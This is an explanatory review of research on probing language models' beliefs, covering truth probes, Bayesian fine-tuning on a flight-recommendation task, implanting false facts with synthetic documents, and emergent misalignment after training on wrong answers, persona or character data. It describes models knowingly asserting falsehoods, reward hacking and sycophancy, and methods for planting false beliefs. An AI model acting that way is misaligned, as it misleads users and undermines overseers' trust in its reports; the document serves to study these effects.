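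Yang and Jia trained probes for correctness on unrelated quiz questions and applied them right after each answer. The probes predicted whether the model would retract an answer better than they predicted whether the answer was wrong. A model tended to keep a wrong answer when the probe scored it as true, even if the model had the knowledge to reject it. Yang and Jia therefore describe what the probes detect as momentary belief instead of truth. Pushing the activations toward "false" made models retract most of their answers, right or wrong, and pushing them toward "true" nearly stopped retraction. Three measures of the model's uncertainty predicted retraction barely better than chance.

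Yang and Jia next fine-tuned the models to continue a right answer with "is the correct answer" and a wrong one with "is not the correct answer". On the birthplace questions, Llama-3.1-8B rejected 85% of its wrong answers, up from 26%. Probes trained on the original model and left unchanged matched the facts more closely than before. The original steering vectors also still worked. Steering in one direction made the fine-tuned model reject practically every answer, and steering in the other cut its rejection of wrong answers to 28%.

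Yang and Jia conclude that fine-tuning gave the model more accurate beliefs and preserved the link between belief and retraction. The steering results support the second conclusion, but the first has another possible explanation. The fine-tuned model states its verdict immediately after the token that the probe reads, so the probe may be detecting the upcoming verdict instead of a more accurate belief. It may also be detecting both, if the model bases its verdict on the belief.

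Even if the beliefs did improve, they need not have become more *readable*. Researchers normally score a probe against the facts, so AUROC depends both on how well the probe reads the model's beliefs and on how often those beliefs are right. Imagine a perfect probe that gives 1 to every statement the model believes and 0 to every other. Let the model be right about a share a of the true statements and the same share of the false ones. A true statement then outscores a false one with probability a², and the two tie with probability 2a(1 − a). With ties counting half,

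AUROC = a² + a(1 − a) = a.

If training raises the model's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.90, the probe's AUROC also rises from 0.75 to 0.90, even though the probe reads every belief perfectly before and after.

### Flights, preferences and Bayes' rule

A good belief about something uncertain is a probability, even though the fact itself is either true or false. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the right probabilities can be calculated, so they could follow a belief from the evidence to the answer.

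A user chooses among three flights in each of five rounds. Each flight o has four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user's hidden preferences θ assign each feature a weight from −1 to 1, and the user picks the flight with the highest utility

U(o, θ) = o·θ.

The assistant recommends a flight in each round and then sees which one the user chose. An ideal assistant updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule,

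P(θ | rounds 1 to i) ∝ P(choice in round i | flights, θ) × P(θ | rounds 1 to i − 1).

The last factor is the prior, the belief before the new choice. The factor before it is the likelihood, which measures how well each possible θ explains the choice, and the left-hand side is the posterior. The assistant then works out each flight's expected utility, its average utility over all possible preferences weighted by their probabilities. These expected utilities give the policy, a probability for recommending each flight:

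P(recommend o) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of o),

where a larger β makes the policy more decisive.

An invented example has two features, price and duration, scaled from 0 to 1. The user may dislike only high prices, θ = (−1, 0), only long flights, θ = (0, −1), or both equally, θ = (−0.5, −0.5). Each possibility starts with probability 1/3. In round one, the flights are (0.2, 0.7), (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), and the user picks the first. A user who cared only about duration would have picked the second, so the probability of that preference drops to zero and the other two rise to 1/2. The average preference is now (−0.75, −0.25).

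| Round two: flight (price, duration) | Expected utility | Utility if the user dislikes only high prices | Utility if the user dislikes both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| (0.3, 0.9) | **−0.45** | **−0.30** | −0.60 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | −0.625 | −0.80 | **−0.45** |

The ideal assistant recommends the second flight. If the user actually dislikes both equally, they will choose the third, but the assistant could not have inferred this from the evidence.

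Tsvilodub and colleagues compared three existing versions of Gemma-2-9B: the original, one trained on the recommendations of the ideal assistant (the Bayes-trained model), and one trained on the flights that users really chose (the choice-trained model). Some of the users' choices can't be inferred from the evidence, and even in the last round the ideal assistant predicts only 81% of the users' choices. The Bayes-trained model agreed with the ideal assistant in 84% of cases, compared with 69% for the choice-trained model. The Bayes-trained model was also better at predicting the users' real choices.

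### What became decodable

Tsvilodub and colleagues probed each model for the policy and for the three quantities in Bayes' rule. For the prior and the posterior, a probe output a probability for each possible weight of a feature. They scored it by its KL divergence from the ideal assistant's belief, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. As a stand-in for the likelihood, they used the change in belief between the third and fourth rounds, which a probe had to predict from the change in activations.

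| | Original model | Choice-trained | Bayes-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior (KL divergence, lower is better) | about as bad as a uniform guess | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Posterior (KL divergence) | no clear signal | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Change in belief (correlation) | no clear signal | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Decoded policy agrees with the ideal assistant | 37% | 71% | 87% |

A uniform guess at the prior gives a divergence of about 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. In both fine-tuned models, the beliefs could be decoded starting in the middle layers, at about layer 15 of 42. Control tasks showed that the probes were not simply flexible enough to fit anything. The same probes recovered far less from the original model, which further supports this.

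This is the best evidence here that fine-tuning can make a belief readable. But the original model performed near chance on the task, so it may not have had a belief for a probe to find. Fine-tuning probably created the belief rather than exposing one that was already there. The probes' targets were also the ideal assistant's beliefs, not the model's own, so the Bayes-trained model's lower divergence means that its beliefs are closer to the ideal, more clearly encoded, or both.

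Tsvilodub and colleagues found that how well a model's belief was decoded in a given case did little to predict how close its recommendations were to ideal, which is a reason for caution in inferring a model's answers from its beliefs. The error of the decoded policy and the difference between the two models together explained 46% of the variation in how far the model's actual policy was from the ideal. When the error of the decoded belief replaced the error of the decoded policy, the figure was 2%.

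The policy result is unsurprising because the policy probe reads the position where the model is about to write a flight's number, so it largely picks up the upcoming answer. The belief result doesn't show that beliefs are irrelevant, because many different beliefs lead to the same recommendation. In the invented example, the assistant recommends the second flight as long as it gives "dislikes only high prices" a probability above 1/3. A belief of 0.9 would be badly wrong but wouldn't change the recommendation. Even with a perfect belief, the model can be unsure when two flights are almost equally good.

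### Changing the belief inside the model

To find out whether the models use their beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced them. For each feature and each direction of preference, they averaged the activations from the 500 training conversations in which the ideal belief was most extreme. They then blended this average v into the model's activations,

h′ = 0.5h + 0.5v,

over eight layers and 33 token positions, starting where the model reads the user's fourth choice. A model that uses the belief should switch to a new flight when the ideal assistant would switch and otherwise keep its recommendation. They averaged the success rates on these two groups, so a model that never changes its answer scores 0.5.

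The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77. Random vectors of the same length barely changed its answers. When the intervention failed, the model had usually kept its old recommendation. When it switched, it chose the right flight about 84% of the time. Patching one layer over a few tokens had almost no effect, so the belief was spread out. In the upper layers, probes could still decode the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the answer.

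The choice-trained model scored only 0.52, although its beliefs could also be decoded. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't act on its beliefs. But they chose the layers and tokens using the Bayes-trained model, so the test may have missed where the choice-trained model uses its beliefs. Giving the choice-trained model the Bayes-trained model's beliefs raised its score to 0.61, and the reverse swap lowered the Bayes-trained model's score to 0.61.

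When a program calculated the recommendations from each model's decoded prior, agreement with the ideal assistant rose by 2 percentage points, to 86%, for the Bayes-trained model and by 9 points, to 78%, for the choice-trained model. The choice-trained model is the closest the study comes to a model whose readable belief is better than its answers. Some of its 9-point gain may come from the program, which has the exact flight features and makes no arithmetic mistakes.

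The pattern is less clear in the other two models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the calculation added 3 points for the Bayes-trained version and 10 for the choice-trained one, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it added 7 and 6, respectively. Replacing the belief had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen, although probes could decode the belief in all three models.

It is also unclear how well such readouts work when the prompt changes. Tsvilodub and colleagues varied the order and reliability of the evidence but not the wording of the request. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) studied how models represent what other people believe. These representations were easier to decode in larger and fine-tuned models, and control tasks gave evidence against a spurious correlation, but the representations were brittle when the prompt varied.

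### Three meanings of "more readable"

A higher probe score after fine-tuning can mean that the model's beliefs are the same but easier to read, because they are more widely separated in its activations. It can also mean that the beliefs have changed to agree better with the probe's labels, or that the probe is detecting a trace of the training.

To test whether fine-tuning makes the signal clearer, researchers would have to hold the model's beliefs fixed. They could keep only the statements on which the model takes the same position before and after fine-tuning, even when challenged, and fit a new probe to each version using the same training statements. A higher score on held-out statements after fine-tuning would then reflect a clearer signal. None of the fine-tuning experiments above includes this comparison.

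*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) offers a good starting design, although it concerns harmful requests. Tsatsos applied frozen probes from four base models to later models built on them, and compared each with a probe fitted on the later model and with a classifier that saw only the text. On prompts whose safe and unsafe versions share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", the frozen probes' AUROC changed by less than 0.03, even though the direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated. The probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on these prompts, but by as little as 0.03 on others, so without the text classifier Tsatsos would have overestimated how much the probes added.

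If the gain instead comes from beliefs that moved toward the labels, it should be concentrated in the statements on which the model's position changed. Scoring the probe against each version's own positions, rather than the facts, should then remove most of the gain. In the retraction study, for example, testing this would mean comparing answers the model newly rejects with those it already rejected before fine-tuning.

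Testing whether a probe detects only traces of fine-tuning requires a different control, in which both classes come from the same model. In Zolfaghari's experiment, this would mean running the correct and wrong answers through both the honest and the dishonest version. A probe trained to separate correct from wrong answers in the honest version should then also work in the dishonest one, if both still represent the difference in the same place. If its scores depend mainly on which version produced the activations, it is detecting those traces. When fine-tuning teaches the claims being tested, the true and false claims also need to appear in training at the same time and equally often. Otherwise, the probe may separate them by how recently the model saw them.

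## Models trained to assert false facts

Models are right about most simple facts, so a probe that reads a model's beliefs will usually agree with a probe that tracks what is true. To tell them apart, researchers can train a model on a falsehood, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and then run a truth probe on that claim. If the model now believes it, a probe that reads belief should score the claim as true, while a probe that tracks the facts should still score it as false.

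Fine-tuning may also teach a model only to repeat the claim. The table gives the score each kind of probe should assign to the falsehood in that case.

| What the probe reads | The model accepts the falsehood | The model only repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's belief | True | False |
| The facts | False | False |
| The answer the model is about to give | True | True |

Neither column on its own tells all three probes apart. Researchers therefore need some models that accept the falsehood and others that only repeat it, and they need a way to tell which is which without the probe. (A probe has no access to the facts except through the model. One that "tracks the facts" would be picking up something that stays tied to them, such as how well a claim fits everything else the model has learned.)

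### Implanting a fact with synthetic documents

The main method for implanting a false fact is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on thousands of invented documents that treat the claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used SDF to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they started from a description of a world in which it is true, including background and consequences. A language model then planned, wrote and revised suitable documents, such as textbook chapters and news articles.

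The training set for one fact had 40,000 of these documents, averaging 500 tokens, and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages and a marker at the top of each synthetic document made the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. For a fixed number of documents, making them more varied hardly changed the models' answers to direct questions, but it made the models apply the fact much more often in other tasks.

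The facts ranged from plausible to absurd. Some were events dated after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were false versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022. There were also subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The egregious facts, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. Plausibility, measured by the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions, explained close to 60% of the variation between facts on most measures of success.

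### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary pre-training. They tested how well such claims generalize, how robust they are and how the model's activations represent them.

The generality tests check whether a model uses the claim when the prompt doesn't mention it. A model trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F was asked to write code for a smart oven, describe safety protocols for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. In the robustness tests, Slocum and colleagues challenged the claim by telling the model that its fine-tuning had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text asserting the claim, and had another model, Claude, argue against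 the claim over four turns.

They ran the same tests on models given a convincing system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) and on models edited with AlphaEdit, which overwrites individual associations in a model's weights. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. The prompted models used the false fact in other tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. The SDF models mostly maintained it, except for some of the egregious facts, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude of it. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

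Even the SDF models were sometimes inconsistent. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to critique a text that stated it. Whether that model believes the law depends on which behaviour is treated as evidence of belief.

### Two probes, two results

To test internal representation, Slocum and colleagues fitted a standard truth probe to the fine-tuned model, using 200 true and false statements about what category a real-world thing belongs to, such as whether a certain airline is a company or a plant. None of these statements concerned the implanted fact. The researchers then ran the probe on multiple-choice questions about that fact, answering each question once correctly and once with the falsehood. They counted an implant as successful when the probe scored the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

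SDF produced this reversal for most facts apart from the egregious ones, as expected if the probe reads belief. But the probe also reversed for the prompted models, which it shouldn't have done if it reads stable beliefs, because those models had often dropped the claim when challenged.

The probe may detect whether an answer fits its context, including the system prompt. Or it may read a momentary belief, as Yang and Jia proposed for retractions. The prompt would change this belief until someone questioned it. When Slocum and colleagues added the instruction to answer from common sense, the probe's truth rating for the falsehood fell more in the prompted models than in the SDF models, which fits both explanations. The probe may also track how probable the text is. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief, and training on 40,000 documents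 makes the model assign a false sentence a much higher probability.

Slocum and colleagues also built a stricter, "adversarial" probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. They labelled the implanted falsehoods "false" because they wanted to find out whether any feature distinguishes them from true statements. Those labels would spoil a probe meant to read belief. The implanted true facts kept the probe from flagging everything the model had learned recently.

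The adversarial probe identified the subtle and egregious falsehoods but missed all the events dated after the training data and three of the five earlier events. In a summary of the work, Slocum and colleagues treat an accurate probe as a sign that the model "knows" the truth, but they note in the paper that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean disbelief. When they broke the probe's direction down into interpretable features, some responded to false statements and hypothetical scenarios, and others to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have partly detected how surprising a claim was.

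The evidence that the models accepted false facts is strongest for the plausible ones. The models defended these facts, the standard probe classified them as true, and the adversarial probe mostly failed to distinguish them from real knowledge, though that probe was run on a smaller model.

### Pretending, and facts supplied in the prompt

Labeling training documents as false does little to stop a model from believing them. When Slocum and colleagues opened each document with a notice that it was synthetic and false, only the egregious facts became harder to implant. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe the claim.

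Telling the model to pretend had a much larger effect. Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations in which a system prompt said the facts were false and told the model to act as if they were true. Once the prompt was removed, the models no longer behaved as if they believed the facts. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed the models' role-playing but not their ordinary answers. These models would be a good test of the likelihood explanation, because they have seen the false claims many times without adopting them.

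Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a model treat any fact in its prompt as its own knowledge, so that researchers would not need a new SDF run for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, placing the relevant fact inside a fixed tag before each document. They then put new facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The model also abandoned these beliefs more easily than SDF beliefs when a user pushed back. Further training that rewarded the model for not citing the tag raised the belief rate again, but Sutradhar and Roger note that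 this may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag.

They therefore also looked at activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation from a middle layer into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's output. These words appeared often for the original model when the tag held a false fact. For the trained model, they appeared about as rarely as they did for true facts, which suggests that it did not register the tagged fact as false.

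Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens on the original model, so it could have stopped working after fine-tuning, as a frozen probe can. It still found falsity words in SDF models for false facts they had not learned, which is evidence against a complete failure. But for false statements outside the tag, it found fewer falsity words in the trained models than in the original, so training may have weakened the signal in general.

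The lens and Slocum and colleagues' standard probe also gave different results for prompted models. When the prompt contained a false fact, the lens indicated falsity in the original Qwen3-8B, whereas the probe scored such facts as true in a prompted Llama. The models and prompts differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

### Training on increasingly wrong answers

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model learns to state things it doesn't believe. They suspected that this could cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

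They worked in four domains: school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. In each, a model wrote wrong answers and then rewrote them three times, making them more wrong each time. Another model rated every answer from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues divided the answers into five levels. One trivia question asked where to go to see the Eiffel Tower. A level 1 answer was Madrid, a level 3 answer was London, and at level 5 the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico. (Madrid and London are equally false, so the lower levels are partly arbitrary.)

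Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B with LoRA on each level in each domain. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability. In all four domains, copies trained on answers that the original model believed less became more misaligned. The correlations were stronger than 0.8 on one set of test questions and 0.7 on another, but each domain had only five levels.

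They also examined what the fine-tuned models believed about new questions from the same domain, and the measures disagreed.

| Measure | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Answers the model writes | As wrong as the answers it was trained on |
| Multiple-choice probabilities | The true answer still beats the false ones |
| Truthfulness probe | Answers at the trained level of wrongness become harder to tell from the truth, especially at the higher levels |

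The multiple-choice questions offered the true answer and one answer from each level, with the letters rotated so that no position had an advantage. Before fine-tuning, the probe and the multiple-choice probabilities agreed. Both separated the truth most easily from the more absurd answers.

### Which readout is the belief?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement "internal inconsistency". But a multiple-choice answer is also a form of expression, even when researchers record the probabilities behind it, so the conflict is between what the model writes and what it chooses. The probe's reading of the activations is closer to what the model writes. An overseer would therefore learn more about the truth here by asking a multiple-choice question than by running the probe, whereas the usual worry is that a model's output hides something a probe could reveal. This is another reason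 to compare probes with output probabilities, as with the logit margin of the model that always answered yes.

The multiple-choice probabilities arguably reflect the model's belief. The fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions, so the habit of writing wrong answers may not carry over to them, and the model may answer from what it knew before fine-tuning. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also uses multiple-choice probabilities to estimate a model's internal beliefs. In that study, training a model to please users weakened the association between what the model had observed and what it claimed from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its claims also diverged from its multiple-choice answers.

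But multiple-choice questions can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. The model can reject "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" because that is a strange location for any building, regardless of what it believes about Paris. A preference for the truth that appears in only one format is also weak evidence of belief. The model that used the inverse cube law in physics problems but rejected it in a critique was inconsistent in the same way.

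The probe has the advantage of scoring a statement without requiring the model to choose an answer, but its decline has several possible causes. The model may have come to accept the wrong answers. Fine-tuning may have moved the truth direction, which a frozen probe would miss, and refitting the probe would help test for this. Emergent misalignment may blur truth representations in general, and testing unrelated statements would help check that. Or the probe may have picked up whether a statement is the sort of answer the model now gives.

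Neither measure alone shows whether the models believe the false facts. The fine-tuned models evidently retain some knowledge of the true answers, since they can still pick them out, but they don't use it when they write. Belief-depth tests could help. If a model says that the Eiffel Tower is in London, researchers could ask it to plan a day trip to the tower from Brussels, or challenge its answer and see whether it goes back to Paris. A model that plans the trip to London and defends its answer is more likely to believe the falsehood than one that drops it at once.

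### Changing one fact at a time

Companies rarely train a model on thousands of wrong answers, but they do update individual facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 12 facts that the original Qwen3.6-27B clearly represented as true, such as the result of the Brexit referendum. For each fact, they built two datasets that asserted something false and a control dataset that asserted the truth.

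To produce the "instructed" answers, they told a model to answer questions about the topic incorrectly, always basing its answers on a false claim (for example, that Remain had won) and never admitting that the claim was false. For the "immersive" answers, they described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this was true. They deleted these instructions before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model saw only questions and answers, and any difference between the two versions had to come from the answers.

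They measured belief with a truthfulness probe, computing

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts.

Suppose that before training, the true statements about a fact score 4 on average and the false ones score 1, with a standard deviation of 2. The margin is then 1.5. If training moves the averages to 2.5 and 2.9, the margin becomes −0.2, which means the false statements now score higher on average than the true ones. Subtracting the two averages removes any shift that affects all scores equally, so this measure avoids the threshold problem of a frozen probe.

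Every model trained on instructed answers asserted its false claim. The more strongly a model still believed the truth, the more misaligned it tended to be, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two sets of test questions. These figures are uncertain because they cover only 12 facts, and a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.35 to 0.93. The 0.96 also appears to leave out Pluto, the one exception, where the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. Older texts describe Pluto as a planet, which might make the probe an unreliable measure of what the model believes about it, but this is speculation.

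The immersive version produced less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. On the twelfth, about mitochondria, it produced less on one set of questions and the same amount on the other. The probe showed that most of the immersive models had come to favour the false claim. The gap between versions was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean. It almost disappeared for some news items, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize, possibly because a model can come to believe a plausible news item without an immersive story. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that false claims about recent events were easy to implant, while those that contradicted basic knowledge were hard.

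### Opposite results from the same kind of probe

The two experiments had opposite probe results, though both seem to support the conclusion that a model becomes misaligned when it asserts what it doesn't believe.

| | Graded wrongness | Single facts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Many wrong answers across one domain | Answers built on one false claim |
| What the model writes afterwards | Wrong answers | The false claim |
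| How well the probe separates true from false in the most misaligned models | Worst | Best |

If the probe measures belief in both experiments, the graded models should have become less misaligned at the higher levels, because the false answers had come closest to replacing the truth there. Instead, they became more misaligned. If the multiple-choice probabilities measure belief, the graded experiment fits the explanation, since those models still preferred the truth, but the single-fact result depends on the probe. The term "internal inconsistency" is used for two different conflicts, between multiple choice and the probe in the graded experiment and between the written claim and the probe in the single-fact experiment.

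The probe may just work less well after the broader training. Learning to answer a whole domain wrongly could disrupt how a model represents truth in that domain, while changing one fact would leave most of that representation intact. The probe's decline in the graded experiment would then be weak evidence about what the model believes.

Misalignment may also depend more on the initial conflict between the model's beliefs and the training answers than on the beliefs that survive training. In the graded experiment, the original model's disbelief in the training answers predicted misalignment. In the single-fact experiment, the beliefs that survived best may have been those that the original model held most firmly. If so, misalignment would grow with the initial conflict in both experiments, and surviving belief would be a by-product. Researchers could check this by comparing facts that the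 original model held equally firmly but that survived training to different degrees.

### Does the inconsistency cause the misalignment?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose that it does, but a correlation across facts can't establish this, because facts differ in many ways besides how well they survive. Comparing the two versions gives better evidence because it holds the fact constant. Harmful content can't explain the difference between the versions, because two content filters flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any false dataset they screened.

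Still, the instructed and immersive answers differed in more than their effect on belief. A classifier that only counted words could tell them apart 89% of the time, although it did little better than chance on a fact it hadn't seen. The instructed answers also scored higher for sycophancy in the original model's activations on all seven facts that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues checked. And at the same level of surviving belief, misalignment rose more slowly in the immersive models, so surviving belief can't fully explain the misalignment. The fine-tuned model may instead have learned from the answers what kind of speaker would write them, and a speaker who knowingly misleads people about one subject, such as mitochondria, might also mislead them about others.

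A direct test would keep the training data the same and change only the belief. Researchers could use SDF to make a model accept a false claim, then fine-tune it on the instructed answers. If the conflict causes the misalignment, this model should become less misaligned than one that still believes the truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test SDF.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, ran a similar test on reward hacking, earning a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of solving it. Learning to reward hack can cause emergent misalignment, but the effect was much smaller when the training prompt described hacking as acceptable. Jose and Stastny first taught Llama 3.3 70B a similar view with about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model's answers supported the view in their belief-depth tests, even in debate. Yet after learning to hack, the models trained on the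 documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to hack without them.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misbehaviour instead of overriding it. If so, a model can pass behavioural tests of belief even though the belief doesn't shape its later learning as expected. The result is only weak evidence against Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' explanation, because whether hacking is acceptable is partly a value judgement. Repeating the experiment with a purely factual claim, and running probes before and after each stage of training, would test that explanation more directly.

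## Role-play, character training and emergent misalignment

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model to play Charles Darwin, using 300 questions such as "Who are you?" and "Do you believe people can truly change?", with answers in his voice. If the model plays the part well, it should also assert false claims that Darwin's contemporaries accepted, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether, without being trained on each one. One short training run therefore gives researchers many such claims, and they can use a probe to check whether the model represents them as true.

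### Matched falsehoods

For each persona, Sturgeon and colleagues had Claude write 120 false statements that the person would probably have accepted ("era-believed") and 120 that the person would have rejected ("era-false"). The two sets cover matching topics, half from the person's own field and half from general knowledge of the period. If training made the model score all falsehoods higher, scores would rise for both sets, but if the model took on Darwin's beliefs, they would rise only for the era-believed set.

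The 15 personas were ten real people, including Herodotus and Richard Nixon, and five character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The two main models were Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen3-8B. Both took on the personas easily. With only a system prompt describing the character, Llama answered every identity question in character. After persona training, it did so 98% of the time. A judge model also scored how well Llama stayed in character on broader questions, giving the trained model 87 out of 100 and the prompted model 59.

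Sturgeon and colleagues' rescaling turns a raw probe score s into

c = (s − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements).

On this scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. The lift of a claim is its c after fine-tuning minus its c before. For example, if false statements average −4 and true ones average 6 in the original model, a claim that scores −2 has c = 0.2. If fine-tuning moves the averages to −5 and 3 and the claim to −1, c becomes 0.5. The lift of 0.3 reflects changes in both the claim's score and the two averages.

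### Three kinds of fine-tuning

Persona training is ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the 300 in-character answers. In Open Character Training, a method from Maiya and colleagues, researchers write a short constitution describing the character's voice and worldview, and a second model answers questions according to it. The model being trained learns to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones, then trains on introspective self-descriptions in the character's voice. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the persona's system prompt in place when they tested both kinds of model.

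Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows narrow training. Betley and colleagues found it in 2025, and it does not require a character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it more strictly: fine-tuning must increase misaligned behaviour on prompts outside the training domain, the misaligned content must also be outside that domain, and the change must be more than a loss of ability. Sturgeon and colleagues produced it in Llama by fine-tuning on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers to open-ended questions rose from 0% to 6%, although such rates depend heavily on which questions researchers ask.

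They then probed false claims in 13 categories unrelated to medicine. In every model they tested, the probe results shifted most for two categories: denials of historical atrocities, such as the claim that Auschwitz was only a labour camp, and praise for the people responsible, such as the claim that Stalin was a great leader. The table gives the lift for these "historical-evil" claims next to the results for the personas' era-believed claims.

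| Llama 3.3 70B | Persona training | Character training | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe lift | 0.05 | 0.124 | 0.28 |
| Defends the claim when challenged | 14% | 62% | 56% |
| Uses the claim in later reasoning | 35% | 70% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that persona training changes what the model says but hardly changes what it represents as true, that emergent misalignment changes both, and that character training falls in between.

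### Problems with the comparison

The three lifts do not measure quite the same thing. The 0.124 for character training is the layer-30 lift of era-believed claims minus that of era-false ones, while the 0.28 is a plain lift at layer 56. At layer 56, the difference is 0.201 for character training and −0.029 for persona training. The layer-56 values are also more trustworthy, because Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their original probe on plain text, and at layers 24 to 30 of Llama it fell to chance on statements in chat format.

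The behavioural percentages for emergent misalignment cover all 13 categories, including neutral facts. The misaligned model also defended ordinary errors, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", at high rates, although the lift for these errors was only 0.01. Across categories, lift was unrelated to how often the model reasoned from a claim. Lift correlated with how often the model defended a claim (about 0.47), but the correlation was not statistically reliable. Sturgeon and colleagues describe this pattern as a general rigidity. The 56% is therefore weak evidence that the model believes the historical-evil claims in particular.

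The personas give clearer behavioural results. The character-trained Llama defended 62% of era-believed claims but only 13.5% of era-false ones. The persona-trained Llama defended 14% of era-believed claims and 0.5% of era-false ones. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character, so these low rates aren't just due to the model abandoning its role under pressure.

The amount of training doesn't explain the gap between persona training and emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, with the same settings as the medical-advice run. The lift was 0.17 and the model defended 3% of the claims, compared with 0.44 and 46% for emergent misalignment. But in the main experiment, emergent misalignment from the same number of examples gave a lift of 0.28, so small differences in lift are weak evidence.

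### Rotation of the truth direction

Researchers measure how far fine-tuning rotates the truth direction by taking the cosine between the directions of probes trained before and after fine-tuning. A cosine of 1 means no rotation.

Sturgeon and colleagues give two values for persona training. The value of 0.97 comes from layer 30, with plain text and 30 personas, including fictional ones such as Gandalf. The value of 0.82 comes from layer 56 and the 15 historical personas. The values for the other two methods also come from layer 56, so 0.82 is the better one to compare with them.

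| Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Persona training | 0.82 | 35° |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.58 | 55° |
| Character training | 0.40 | 66° |

Sturgeon and colleagues contrast the 0.58 with the 0.97 and suggest that emergent misalignment changes a model's worldview, while role-play only selects a character the model already contains. With 0.82, the contrast is much smaller. Character training also rotated the direction more than emergent misalignment did, but produced a smaller lift. Rotation therefore seems a poor measure of how much a model's beliefs have changed. As in the quarter-turn example, the direction can rotate while true and false statements stay just as far apart.

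Rotation affects what a frozen probe can detect. In the simplest case, where the whole separation between true and false turns by some angle, a frozen probe registers each movement multiplied by the cosine of that angle. At a cosine of 0.40, a movement of 0.20 would register as 0.08.

### What survives with a frozen probe

| Llama 3.3 70B, layer 56 | Refitted probe | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment: lift for denial of atrocities | 0.29 | 0.48 |
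| Emergent misalignment: lift for praise of perpetrators | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Character training: rise of era-believed claims relative to era-false ones | 0.201 | 0.04 |
| Character training: fall of truths that the era rejected, relative to truths it accepted | 0.146 | Not confirmed |

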